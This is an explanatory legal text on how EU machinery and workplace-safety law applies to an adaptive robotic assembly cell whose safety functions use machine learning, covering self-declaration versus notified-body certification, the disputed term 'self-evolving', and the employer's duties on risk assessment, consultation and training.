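Before selling the assembly cell, its builder has to prove that the cell meets the essential requirements. Under the EU's Machinery Directive, the builder produces this proof itself, and no outsider has to review it before the sale, even if a learned model keeps the arm away from the operator. The Machinery Regulation requires outside certification for some safety functions that use machine learning, but people disagree about which ones.

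### The steps before sale under the Machinery Directive

The manufacturer first compiles a technical file. Under Annex VII of the Directive, the file contains a description of the machine, drawings of the machine and its control circuits, calculations, test reports, a list of the standards used, a copy of the instructions and the risk assessment. The risk assessment documents must list the essential requirements that apply, describe the protective measures and state the residual risks (those that remain despite the measures).

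The manufacturer keeps this file for at least ten years after making the machine, or the last unit of a series, and has to show it only when a national authority gives reasons for asking. If the manufacturer fails to produce it, the authority may treat that as sufficient grounds to doubt that the machine complies.

The manufacturer also writes the instructions and carries out a conformity assessment procedure. It then signs a declaration of conformity to accompany the machine and attaches the CE marking. No authority issues or approves the marking.

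Article 12 determines the procedure, which depends on whether the machine is on the list in Annex IV:

- If the machine is not on the list, the manufacturer carries out internal checks, with no outside involvement.
- If the machine is on the list and the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, it may choose between internal checks, type-examination and full quality assurance.
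- If the machine is on the list but such standards do not exist, or the manufacturer has not followed them in full, it must choose between type-examination and full quality assurance.

Type-examination and full quality assurance both involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to certify certain products before sale. In a type-examination, the body examines the file and a sample machine. In full quality assurance, it approves and monitors the manufacturer's system for designing, making and testing its machines.

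### Self-declaring a learned safety function

Annex IV has 23 entries, most of which name a kind of machine with a long record of injuries, such as hand-fed planers, manually loaded presses and vehicle lifts. None mentions robots or machine learning. The builder of the assembly cell can therefore use internal checks, even if a learned model alone controls when the arm stops and no harmonised standard covers such models. Engineers have understood circular saws for well over a century, yet a company that builds a hand-fed one needs a notified body if it departs from the standard.

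Some adaptive machines are on the Annex IV list for reasons unrelated to their adaptation. A press brake that a worker loads by hand, for example, is usually on it whether or not its screen adapts to that worker. The list also includes protective devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions, but only when a supplier sells them separately. A notified body has to examine a separately sold person detector that uses machine learning if no harmonised standard fully covers it. No outside examination is required if the cell's builder trains the same detector and builds it into the cell.

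Self-declaration does not relax the requirements. A builder may not lawfully sign the declaration unless it can show that its learned protective distance is safe. But no one else judges its evidence until an authority asks for the file, which may not happen before an accident.

### What to record about adaptation

The Directive does not mention training data or models. However, the file has to demonstrate that the machine complies, and circuit diagrams cannot demonstrate that a learned detector notices people. The instructions must cover the intended use, the residual risks, the protective measures that the user has to take and, if necessary, the training of operators. For an adaptive cell, the two documents should record at least the following:

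| Subject | In the technical file | In the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Each limit, the reason for it, and proof that learning cannot change it | The speeds, distances and profiles that operators may encounter |
| Training data | Where the data came from, which people and conditions they cover, and the known gaps | Conditions of use that follow from the gaps, such as clothing the detector may not recognise |
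| Tests | The exact version tested, the number and kind of trials, and every failure | Checks that the employer can repeat, and how often |
| In-service learning | What can change, what triggers a change, and the model's state at delivery | How to pause the learning and restore an earlier state |
| Residual risks | The remaining risks and the estimates behind them | A plain description of each, with what the employer should do about it |
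| Training needs | The operator skills that the risk assessment takes for granted | The training required for each profile or mode |

The file stays with the manufacturer, so anything the employer has to act on belongs in the instructions, especially gaps in the training data. If the manufacturer knows that the detector's training data included no insulated winter jackets but records this only in the file, the employer may issue such jackets without realising that they could affect detection.

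Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, if sensor data control a machine's safety-related operations, the technical file must, where appropriate, describe the system's capabilities and limitations and the data, development, testing and validation processes behind it. This duty applies to sensor-fed, remotely driven and autonomous machines whether or not they are "self-evolving", so a builder cannot avoid it by arguing that a cell with a detector that no longer learns falls outside that term.

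National authorities may also demand the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. Source code is less useful for checking learned models than ordinary programs. The Regulation defines it as the installed software in a programming language that people can understand. For a neural network, this code may show how the network processes an image, but what the network has learned is stored in a large set of numbers that nobody can read as they would read code. An inspector will usually learn more from the test results or from running the model on new examples, so the builder should keep a working copy of every version it delivers.

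Under the Regulation, manufacturers may supply the instructions in digital form, but users must be able to print and download them and to open them during a breakdown. A cell that shows each operator only help suited to their profile does not meet this duty by itself. The builder must also provide the complete instructions in a form that does not adapt.

### The Machinery Regulation's two lists

Annex I of the Regulation replaces Annex IV of the Directive and divides the listed products into two parts. Part B includes most of the old list. Manufacturers of Part B products can still use internal checks if they follow harmonised standards, or similar Commission specifications, that are specific to the product and cover all relevant requirements. Manufacturers of Part A products must use a notified body even if they follow every standard. Manufacturers of unlisted machines still use internal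 checks.

Four of the six entries in Part A are mechanical products, such as vehicle lifts. Item 5 covers separately sold components that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Item 6 covers machines with embedded systems of this kind, where those systems have not been placed on the market separately. Item 6 therefore removes the advantage that the Directive gives to builders who train their own detectors instead of buying them.

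The Commission may put a category in Part A only if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards, recurring accidents or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology. The case for listing items 5 and 6 rests on missing standards and uncertain methods, because the Commission had no accident data on learning machines. The Commission can move a category to Part B once these reasons no longer hold.

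Manufacturers of Part A products have three options. They can obtain a type-examination certificate and then make sure every unit matches the approved type, which suits a cell built in series. They can have a full quality assurance system approved. Or they can have a notified body verify a single machine, which suits a cell built for one customer.

Type-examination is hard to apply to machines that keep learning in use, because the notified body approves a sample and each delivered unit may soon behave differently from it. The approved type therefore has to include the limits on learning as well as the model's state at delivery.

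Builders can apply for certificates before the Regulation takes effect. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), type-examination certificates are valid for at most five years from the date of issue, but builders can use them only from 20 January 2027. A certificate issued in early December 2026 would therefore be unusable for about the first seven weeks of its validity.

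### What "self-evolving" might mean

The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. In an online article, Cristal Standards (2025) sets out two readings of the term. The narrow reading covers only systems that continue to learn after deployment, while the broad reading also covers frozen models, because their parameters adapted to data during training. Cristal Standards warns that the term covers much more than many technologists might assume, and notes that the great majority of AI systems in use finish learning before deployment. The broad reading would therefore require outside certification for many more products.

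The *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), a joint letter from industry to the Commission, complains that companies, notified bodies and authorities may each adopt a different reading, but it does not endorse either one. Safety functions are built deep into a machine's architecture, so a manufacturer needs to know early in the design whether its product will need a certificate.

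The Commission and the notified bodies have not formally chosen a reading either, but their descriptions of these products fit the broad reading better. The European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the minutes of an April meeting, refers to "AI powered safety features". A sheet from the notified bodies treats items 5 and 6 as high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. Under that Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so the definition also includes systems that do not.

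The wording of the Regulation favours the narrow reading. Engineers stop changing a frozen model before delivery, and it does not evolve by itself. If every use of machine learning counted, the word "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". The rule on risk assessment also uses the term for hazards that arise during a machine's lifecycle as its behaviour evolves, which makes little sense for a model that stays the same. The Commission's 2021 proposal had listed safety software "including AI systems", which would have covered frozen models, but Parliament and the Council replaced that phrase with a more specific one.

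The purpose of the list favours the broad reading. A frozen detector can miss a person for reasons that nobody can find in its code, and the methods for assessing it are nearly as uncertain as those for a detector that keeps learning. The narrow reading would also leave items 5 and 6 with very little to cover, because few manufacturers are likely to let a safety function keep learning in a customer's factory, and section 1.2.1 forbids any learned change that could be hazardous. It would be odd to create a certification category mainly for products that can so rarely be sold lawfully.

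The narrow reading is somewhat more convincing, because a law that imposes a costly procedure should make clear who has to follow it. But a builder with a frozen model in a safety function would be taking a considerable risk by relying on it. If an authority adopts the broad reading, the builder will have used the wrong procedure, and the authority can make it put this right and, if it does not, restrict sales or order a recall. If the builder goes to a notified body and the narrow reading prevails, it has lost time and a fee. (Strictly speaking, the Regulation prescribes internal checks for unlisted machines, so the certificate would then have no official function. The test results would still be useful evidence for the file.)

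### The assembly cell under both readings

If the builder delivers the cell by 19 January 2027, it can self-declare every variant. For later deliveries, the answer depends on whether the model performs a safety function and, in some cases, on the meaning of "self-evolving":

| Variant of the cell | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Screen adapts, frozen model or in-service learning | Self-declaration | Self-declaration |
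| Handover speed adapts, frozen or learning, and a separate safety controller enforces the limits | Self-declaration | Self-declaration |
| Handover speed adapts, frozen, and protection depends on the model choosing a safe speed | Self-declaration | Notified body |
| Handover speed adapts with in-service learning, and protection depends on the model | Notified body | Notified body |
| Protective distance adapts, frozen model | Self-declaration | Notified body |
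| Protective distance adapts with in-service learning | Notified body | Notified body |

The first row applies to a screen that only adjusts how much help it gives. If the operator profile also determines who may use the fastest handovers, the model that infers the profile performs a safety function, and the builder should classify it the same way as the protective distance.

The builder can avoid the dispute by keeping the learned model outside the safety functions. For example, a conventional scanner could enforce a minimum distance that is adequate on its own, with the model able only to lengthen it. If the model fails, the operator still has the protection that the risk assessment relies on, so the model arguably does not ensure a safety function. This argument fails if the builder cites the longer distance in the file as a necessary protective measure.

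A design must be acceptable before it can be certified, so the notified body in the last row of the table would have to refuse to certify a cell that can learn a hazardous distance.

### What the notified body examines

Item 6 applies to a machine "in respect only of those systems" that have self-evolving behaviour. The notified bodies agreed in June 2025 to assess only the embedded system, not the complete machine, and the Commission's expert group endorsed this position on 7 November 2025. The sheet recording this position is general guidance for notified bodies and does not bind a court, but it follows the text of the Regulation closely.

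This limit keeps the cost in proportion. A notified body does not have to check the cell's conveyor or wiring just because a camera uses machine learning. However, many accidents could arise from the way the embedded system and the rest of the cell work together. For example, a detector might recognise every approaching person in time for an arm that stops in 0.40 seconds, but the arm in this cell needs 0.65 seconds. The sheet does not explain where the embedded system ends, such as whether it includes the brakes. The builder should agree the boundary with the notified body in writing and do its own checks on everything outside it.

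When a notified body takes part in one of the Part A procedures, its identification number follows the CE marking. An employer who sees the number on the cell may wrongly assume that an independent expert has approved the whole machine. The employer should therefore ask for the certificate and check what it covers.

At the April 2025 meeting, Ireland asked whether machines with AI would need two notified bodies, one for machinery and one for AI. The notified bodies answered that they would not. In a further sheet, also endorsed in November 2025, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery concluded from Article 43(3) of the AI Act that a machinery body could also check the Act's requirements if it met conditions on independence and competence. That provision has not applied to machinery since the 2026 amending regulation, so the sheet has lost its legal basis.

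### Standards under the Machinery Regulation

A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers, and an authority can rebut that presumption. If the builder follows a robot standard that does not deal with learned detection, the standard helps to prove that the arm and its guards comply, but not that the detector does. The builder has to describe in the file which other specifications it used for the detector and how they meet the requirements.

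Manufacturers cannot simply carry over the standards they use under the Directive, because the European Commission has to cite them again under the Regulation. According to the draft minutes of its expert group's April 2026 meeting, the Commission had not yet published its first decision citing standards under the Regulation, although it called this a priority. By then, the standards organisations and the Commission's consultants were reviewing about 670 existing standards. The Commission expected to attach restrictions to some of them, particularly for new requirements such as those on AI. A restricted standard would still help manufacturers show that a scanner or a guard conforms, but would give no presumption of conformity for a learned safety function.

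New standards for AI have also been slow to appear. In January 2025 the Commission asked the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on AI-powered safety functions. These were to build on general standards under the AI Act, and the most urgent work was due by 20 January 2026. At the April 2025 meeting, the CEN-CENELEC representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that this might be because few machines used AI for safety. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Regulation.

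Missing standards make the notified body's work harder for Part A products but do not change the procedure. For Part B products, they can make a notified body compulsory. When a machinery association asked whether manufacturers would be exempt if standards came late, the Commission replied that this was not legally possible. A separately sold person detector with a frozen model falls under Part B even on the narrow reading, because Part B lists all protective devices that detect people. Its supplier cannot use internal checks until a suitable standard covers the detector's learned functions. The dispute over "self-evolving" therefore matters most for frozen models that a builder trains and installs in its own machines.

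### The Commission's unfinished guide

Many manufacturers hoped that the Commission's guide to the Regulation would settle the question. A main editorial group and five subgroups are writing it, one of which deals with AI-based safety functions and safety software. According to IBF Solutions, the four chapters released so far as a "Temporary and Partial Publication" cover cybersecurity and control systems, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI-based safety functions.

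The Commission planned to publish the complete guide in the last quarter of 2026. Even on that schedule, builders will have at most a few months, and possibly only weeks, to act on the AI chapter before 20 January 2027. Designing a new cell can take far longer, and industry had asked for at least 24 months.

The guide will not be binding. The Commission told its experts in April 2025 that only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations. If the guide adopts the broad reading, a manufacturer could challenge it in court, but few would want to delay a product for the years this might take. Inspectors and notified bodies will probably still follow the guide.

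### What the 2026 amending regulation changed

The AI Act has its own requirements for high-risk AI systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Annex I of the AI Act divides the relevant product laws into two sections. For products under the laws in Section A, the high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B, they reach manufacturers only through changes to the product law itself. Machinery used to be in Section A. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this in four steps:

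1. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The AI Act still determines which AI systems in machines are high-risk, but its requirements for them no longer apply directly.
2. It obliged the Commission to add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules that the Commission adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. The additions must reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.
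3. It required these delegated acts to apply by 2 August 2028.
4. It allowed manufacturers to use harmonised standards under the AI Act until there are standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation.

The move affects only AI that is high-risk because of its role in a product. The AI Act's rules on monitoring workers are separate and remain in place.

The interim use of AI Act standards may not help manufacturers much at first. The relevant article, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, applies the presumption of conformity to the essential requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems". Annex III has no requirements under that heading until the Commission adds them. Manufacturers could argue that the presumption already extends to the existing clauses on self-evolving behaviour, but the text is unclear on this. The AI Act standards are also late, which the amending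 regulation gives as a reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

### Which machines the new requirements will reach

According to a UK government memorandum in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, AI in machinery is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product is listed in Part A or Part B of Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. Part B products count even if the manufacturer can avoid outside assessment by following standards.

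The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore determines whether the builder of an assembly cell with a frozen model in a safety function needs a notified body, and whether it will have to meet the new AI requirements in 2028. Both obligations apply on the broad reading, but neither does on the narrow one, because the cell is then unlisted.

The amending regulation also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI that a manufacturer uses solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation no longer counts. This should exclude the cell's adaptive screen and, if a separate controller enforces the limits, its adaptive handover speed. But AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety still counts, so a builder cannot escape the rules by calling the protective distance a productivity feature.

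### Double regulation or lost protection?

Manufacturers argued that the two laws together would make them do the same work twice. EUROGIP describes the fear that a manufacturer would assess its AI safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine, including that component, under the Machinery Regulation. Businesses that met with the UK government in Belfast were mainly concerned about the complexity of complying with both regimes. Companies would have had to follow two unfinished sets of standards and guidance.

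The duplication would probably have been smaller than this suggests, because the AI Act already let manufacturers combine its risk management and documentation with what product law required, and Article 43(3) made the AI requirements part of the machinery assessment. Industry's argument about clarity is stronger. A company that builds presses or robot cells knows machinery law well, and it will find one list of requirements in Annex III easier to apply than a second law that also covers recruitment software and credit scoring.

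The trade union confederation ETUC opposed the change. Ståhl and Romani (2026) put its case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, arguing that lawmakers have replaced clear, directly applicable duties with rules that are not yet written, and that the result could be weaker. In their view, AI Act standards cannot fill the gap in the meantime because they can only explain how to meet existing legal duties. They want the Commission to act well before the deadline and to show how it will carry over each safeguard.

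Ståhl and Romani also write that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act. They are right about quality management and the detailed rules on training data, but the Regulation does limit what machines may learn, require records of safety decisions and make a notified body compulsory for self-evolving safety functions. Their description of a two-year limbo also needs some qualification. The AI Act's requirements for AI in products were originally due to apply in August 2027, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 August 2028 for the products that stayed in Section A. The requirements would not have applied to machinery before that date even if it had stayed there.

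The unions' concern about what happens after that date is harder to answer because, if the Commission is late, the AI Act's requirements do not come back into force for machinery. Manufacturers would then have no equivalent duties until the delegated acts applied. The acts also only have to "reflect" those requirements, which leaves the Commission some room to adapt them. It must ensure a consistent level of protection, but the unions and manufacturers may well disagree about whether a shorter or simpler rule does that.

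Ståhl and Romani illustrate the danger with a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague and keeps no record that could explain why. If the brake uses a frozen model that the forklift's manufacturer trained and built in, the narrow reading of "self-evolving" would leave it off the list. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would then not have applied to it even before the 2026 change, and the Machinery Regulation's duty to record safety decisions would not apply either. The driver's protection therefore depends more on how this undefined term is interpreted than on the move from Section A to Section B.

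## What the employer must do before the machine is used

Once the builder has declared the assembly cell compliant, it can sell the cell. Before anyone may use the cell, the factory that buys it must meet its duties as an employer under two European Union laws, neither of which mentions machine learning: the Framework Directive, *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), and the Work Equipment Directive, *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009).

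### How far the employer's responsibility goes

Article 5(1) of the Framework Directive requires the employer to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Read literally, this could make the employer responsible for every injury at the cell, even if the arm had learned a movement that nobody at the factory could have predicted.

British law requires employers to ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the European Commission took the United Kingdom to court over those words. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), Case C-127/05, the European Court of Justice dismissed the action. It held that Article 5(1) of Directive 89/391/EEC requires employers to provide a safe working environment, as defined by Articles 6 to 12 and the more specific directives. The article does not oblige member states to hold employers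 liable for accidents that were not their fault.

The Court found only that the Commission, which had to prove its case, had not shown how the British wording narrowed the duty. It did not endorse the wording as correct. The Commission had already conceded that employers need not provide a risk-free workplace. The judgment therefore settles more about liability after an accident than about how much prevention the Directive requires.

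If the cell's model misjudges an operator and the arm strikes a hand, the employer's position in a country without no-fault liability will depend largely on what it did beforehand. Article 5(4) lets states limit an employer's responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control, or for exceptional events whose consequences could not have been prevented even with all due care. An employer that buys a machine because it adapts to people can foresee that the machine will sometimes adapt wrongly, so it will gain little by arguing that nobody could have known what the cell would learn.

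The British test would probably lead to the same result. As the United Kingdom described it to the Court, an employer had to show that preventing the risk would have taken money, time or trouble grossly out of proportion to the risk, regardless of the employer's finances. The factory would struggle to show this if it could have turned off a learning function that saved two seconds per part.

An employer that enlists outside safety experts remains responsible under Article 5(2), even for an assessment that a consultant wrote. Workers also have duties under Article 13, such as not arbitrarily changing safety devices. An operator who moves with exaggerated care so that the machine will shorten its protective distance arguably breaches that duty, but the employer is still responsible under Article 5(3).

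### Why the CE marking is not enough

The Work Equipment Directive contains two separate tests. Article 4 requires a machine to comply with the EU product law that applies to it. Article 3 also requires it to be suitable for the work and safe for people to use in the conditions of that workplace. Article 4 applies "without prejudice to Article 3", so a machine can pass one test and fail the other.

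The CE marking is relevant mainly to Article 4, and it is not conclusive even there. The article requires the machine to comply, not just to carry a mark, and the builder of the cell usually attaches the mark itself. The builder also could not have carried out the Article 3 test, because it considered the operators it could foresee but did not know who would work each shift, how well the bench would be lit or how many parts management would require.

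This matters more for an adaptive cell than for an ordinary press, because the cell's behaviour depends partly on the buyer's workforce. The manufacturer's instructions are the right place to start, and the European Commission's guide calls them an essential tool for employers in applying the Work Equipment Directive. But they cannot describe the buyer's workers, because the manufacturer has never met them.

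The Machinery Regulation does not change these duties, but it creates a small drafting problem. Article 4 of the Work Equipment Directive refers to any relevant "Community directive" and applies the minimum technical requirements in Annex I where there is none. According to the Commission's guide, machines sold under the Machinery Directive do not have to meet those requirements. From 20 January 2027, however, the law on new machinery will be a regulation, so a literal reading of Article 4 would extend the Annex I requirements to machines delivered under it. A court would more likely treat the Regulation as the Machinery Directive's successor, and the practical difference would be small, because the Regulation covers most of the same subjects in more detail.

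### Adapting the work to the individual

Article 6(2) lists nine principles of prevention, beginning with avoiding risks, evaluating those that remain and combating them at source. Article 6(2)(d) seems to fit adaptive machines closely. It requires employers to adapt the work to the individual, especially in designing workplaces and choosing equipment and methods, with a view to "alleviating monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate". A builder could easily use this as a sales argument, since a cell that slows down for a tired operator appears to meet this requirement for the employer.

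It does only part of the job, because the work also includes targets, breaks and the division of tasks, and the cell controls none of these. In the earlier example, the cell slows down for the first two hours and the operator then has to hurry to meet the day's target. The employer could preserve the benefit by lowering the target by 72 parts. INCLUSIVE's own partners named this risk to Sabattini and colleagues, saying that production needs could lead the system to put more strain on workers instead of helping them.

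The employer's duty concerns work at a *predetermined* rate, whereas the Machinery Directive tells manufacturers to avoid a *machine-determined* rate. If a supervisor fixes the pace at one part every 20 seconds, the rate is predetermined but not machine-determined. In the adaptive cell, an algorithm determines the pace and nobody sets it in advance. If there is a daily target, however, the work is still predetermined, because the target fixes the rate in advance over the whole shift. An employer who sets such a target therefore cannot claim that buying the cell has ended predetermined work.

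Adaptation can also make work more monotonous. Step-by-step guidance helps a novice, but an experienced assembler who has to confirm every step has less to think about and decide. *Automation of tasks*, an infographic from the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), lists loss of autonomy among the risks of automation, along with fear of job loss, a lack of social interaction and over-reliance on technology. It also lists benefits, including a lower workload and less exposure to hazardous environments.

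An employer can meet Article 6(2)(d) without sensors by asking workers which pace, tasks and help suit them and organising the work accordingly. The principle of adapting to technical progress does not oblige the employer to buy an adaptive machine either, at least while the evidence that such machines reduce strain remains so weak.

The principle that collective protection comes before individual protection favours a fixed protective distance. Its drafters were probably thinking of preferring guards to gloves, but the same reasoning applies here. A fixed distance protects anyone who approaches the arm, whereas a distance learned from one operator may be wrong for a colleague who steps in to help.

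### A written assessment of every risk

Article 9 requires the employer to have an assessment of the risks at work, including those facing groups of workers exposed to particular risks. Two early judgments established how much this requirement covers.

In Case C-49/00, decided in November 2001, the European Court of Justice held that member states must require employers to assess all sources of risk in the workplace. Italy's legislation referred to a specified set of risks without making clear that employers had to assess others as well. *Framework Directive up before ECJ* (2002), an article in the trade union publication TUTB Newsletter, describes the ruling. According to Eurogip's *L'obligation d'évaluer les risques professionnels* (2007), all the other countries in the then 15-member EU had transposed this duty correctly.

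The ruling matters for adaptive machines because a standard checklist may not cover them. If the factory's form covers moving parts, noise and chemicals, but not what happens when the cell mistakes one operator for another, the employer has to add that risk. The ruling concerns which risks an employer must assess. It does not settle how deeply the employer must investigate each one, or what to do about a model whose future behaviour nobody can predict.

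Article 6(1) requires employers to be "alert to the need to adjust these measures" when circumstances change, and a production cell that learns will certainly change them. The assessment should therefore state which behaviour it covers, such as handovers at up to 0.5 metres per second, and which events would make it out of date.

The Court also upheld a complaint that Italian law did not oblige employers to bring in outside prevention services when they lacked the necessary skills themselves. Article 7 of the Framework Directive requires this. According to the TUTB Newsletter, many Italian firms used the doctor who carried out their health surveillance. A doctor may be able to judge whether the cell's pace is tiring, but few could judge its stopping distance or its training data. A small workshop that buys an adaptive machine will often need outside help with these.

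In the other judgment, *Case C-5/00* (2002), the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany for exempting employers with ten or fewer workers from keeping documents on the results of their assessments. A three-person joinery with an adaptive woodworking machine therefore needs a written assessment too, although Article 9(2) allows states to set less demanding requirements for how small firms draw it up.

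### What to ask the supplier

An employer cannot see from the outside how a cell adapts, and machinery law gives it no right to read the manufacturer's technical file. The best time to ask questions is before placing the order, while a refusal can still cost the supplier the sale. The employer should ask at least the following:

- What does the machine change, and which data does it use to decide?
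- What are the highest speed, the greatest force and the shortest protective distance it can ever select, and what enforces those limits?
- Does it go on learning after delivery? If so, can the factory turn the learning off and restore an earlier state?
- Which people and working conditions did the training and test data include?
- What does it do when a sensor fails or it cannot identify the operator?
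- Can the supplier change the software remotely, and will it give notice first?

The supplier can answer all of these questions without revealing a trade secret. For example, it can state the machine's top speed without explaining how the model chooses among lower speeds. A supplier that doesn't know the top speed has probably never set a limit, which should worry the employer more than secrecy.

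If the supplier refuses to answer, the employer should buy from someone else. If the cell is already in the factory and the manufacturer has supplied a way to turn off the adaptation, the employer can do so and then assess the cell as an ordinary machine.

Otherwise the employer has to assume the worst case the hardware allows. Suppose the arm's data sheet gives a top speed of 2 metres per second. With the same reaction time and brakes as in the earlier calculations, the arm would need 1.3 seconds to stop. The detection field would have to extend about 4.3 metres, made up of 2.9 metres for the person's approach and reach and 1.4 metres for the arm's travel. An operator cannot take parts from an arm that has to stop whenever someone comes within that distance, so the employer would have to run the cell without anyone beside it or leave it switched off.

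Article 3(2) of the Work Equipment Directive allows employers to minimise risks that they cannot fully remove. An employer that does not know how large a risk is cannot show that it has minimised that risk, so Article 3(2) does not justify using the cell. If the supplier's instructions omit a residual risk that the operators need to know about, the machine itself may also breach the law, and the employer can report the cell to the market surveillance authorities.

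### Three operators at one bench

Suppose the supplier has answered. The cell adapts its screen and its handover speed, a conventional scanner enforces a fixed protective distance, and a beep announces each change of speed. Three people will take turns at the bench: a novice in their first week, an assembler with 15 years' experience and a worker with reduced hearing.

| Operator | What could go wrong | What the employer does before first use | Further question for the supplier |
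|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows the screen without understanding the cell, and is helpless when a part jams or the guidance is wrong | Locks the most cautious profile until training is complete, and has the novice practise stopping the arm and clearing a jam without guidance | What moves an operator to a faster profile, and can a supervisor block it? |
| Experienced worker | Reaches by habit after the rhythm has changed, or gets faster and faster handovers because of a calm heart rate | Lets the worker set a maximum pace and turn off the guidance, but not the warnings | Does a calm reading ever raise the pace, and by how much? |
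| Worker with reduced hearing | Misses the beep, or keeps turning to check on the arm, which the model may mistake for strain | Has the supplier activate a light that the operator can see from both the bench and the tray, and tests it during production | Which signals rely on sound, and did people with reduced hearing take part in the tests? |

If the cell changes speed six times a shift and the operator misses one beep in four, the operator will miss the warning for 330 speed changes in a year of 220 shifts. The scanner should still prevent a serious collision. But an operator who is surprised by the arm more than once a day will find it hard to work calmly, and may fumble parts or pull a hand back into something hard.

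The assessment should give all three workers the same care. The experienced worker could easily get the least attention because the other two seem to need more help, but this worker is the most likely to receive the fastest handovers and has the strongest habits from older machines.

The Framework Directive requires the employer to look at individuals in this way. The employer must consider workers' capabilities when giving them tasks (Article 6(3)(b)) and protect particularly sensitive groups against the dangers that specifically affect them (Article 15). Neither duty justifies keeping the worker with reduced hearing away from the cell if a light would solve the problem. Physical limitations are common in factories. Sabattini and colleagues found that missing fingers were a typical impairment among operators of woodworking machines.

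The light should be enabled for every operator, so that nobody has to register a hearing problem with the cell. Ear protection or a noisy hall can also keep people with perfect hearing from hearing a beep. The written assessment can refer to "operators who may not hear the signal" without naming anyone, which keeps health data out of a document that other people will read.

### Informing and consulting workers

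Article 10 of the Framework Directive requires the employer to ensure that workers or their representatives receive the necessary information about the risks and protective measures at each type of workstation. Representatives with specific responsibility for safety must also have access to the risk assessment. Article 8 of the Work Equipment Directive adds that the information must be understandable to the workers concerned and must cover foreseeable abnormal situations. The employer must also inform people who work near the machine but never use it, so a forklift driver who passes the cell needs to know that the arm's speed varies.

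Consultation has to start much earlier, at the planning stage. Article 6(3)(c) requires employers to consult workers or their representatives on both the planning and the introduction of new technologies. The consultation must cover how the choice of equipment will affect safety and health. Article 11 adds that it must take place "in advance and in good time" and that workers may make proposals. If the factory consults its staff only after signing the contract, they can still comment on details such as bench height, but it is too late for them to propose a cell that does not measure heart rates.

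The same duty to consult probably applies if the employer later switches on a learning function that was inactive at delivery, because the technology is new to the people who work with it. Even if a court disagreed, Article 11 would still require consultation on any measure that may substantially affect safety and health.

The Directive gives workers no veto, so an employer that has consulted them properly may go ahead against their advice unless national law gives workers stronger rights. Workers who consider the protective measures inadequate can appeal to the national safety authority. Employers also have a practical reason to consult, because operators, unlike most suppliers, know which shortcuts people take and which alarms they ignore.

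Many employers appear to skip this step. EU-OSHA's *Prolonged sitting, psychosocial risks and digitalisation top workplace safety and health concerns* (2025) reports the first results of a 2024 survey of more than 41,000 workplaces in 30 European countries:

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult employees about the effects of digital technology on safety and health (workplaces that use at least one such technology) | 24% | 35% |
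| Involve employees in designing measures against psychosocial risks, such as stress | 61% | 55% |
| Cover digital technologies in risk assessments | – | 43% |
| Offer training on the use of digital technologies | – | 42% |

The respondents were the people who knew most about safety management at each workplace. They have some reason to present it favourably, so the true consultation rates may be lower. However, the survey covers all kinds of digital technology, and a workplace that has introduced nothing new for years may have had nothing to consult on. The figures therefore suggest that consultation is far from routine, but they do not show that 65% of these employers are breaking the law.

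Workers described a similar situation in EU-OSHA's *OSH Pulse*, a spring 2022 survey of 25,683 people in the 27 EU countries. Only 43% said their workplace consulted workers about the stressful aspects of their work. EU-OSHA's *From worker participation to digitalisation*, which compares the employer surveys of 2014, 2019 and 2024, notes that labour inspectorates are visiting less often, so employers also face less external pressure.

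Apart from musculoskeletal problems, the risks that companies most often linked to digital technology in the 2024 survey were higher work intensity (34%), information overload (32%) and blurred boundaries between work and private life (27%). An adaptive pace could increase work intensity, and an adaptive screen could increase information overload. The percentages measure how many companies report a risk, not how many people it has harmed, and they don't separate adaptive machines from others.

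### Training for a machine that changes

Article 12 of the Framework Directive requires the employer to train each worker on recruitment, after a transfer or change of job, and when introducing new equipment or technology or changing existing equipment. The training must be specific to the workstation, take place during working hours and cost the worker nothing. The experienced assembler therefore needs training on the new cell, just as the novice does.

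Trainers usually demonstrate a fixed sequence and have people repeat it, but an operator who has learned only one sequence may be lost when an adaptive cell changes profile. The employer should demonstrate every profile the operator may encounter, explain what triggers a change, and then concentrate on what stays the same, such as the emergency stop and the way to clear a jam. Operators also need to know how to return to a slower pace and whom to tell if the cell behaves oddly. Article 8 protects workers from any disadvantage if they leave a dangerous area because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. The employer should make clear that this applies even if the screen shows that everything is normal.

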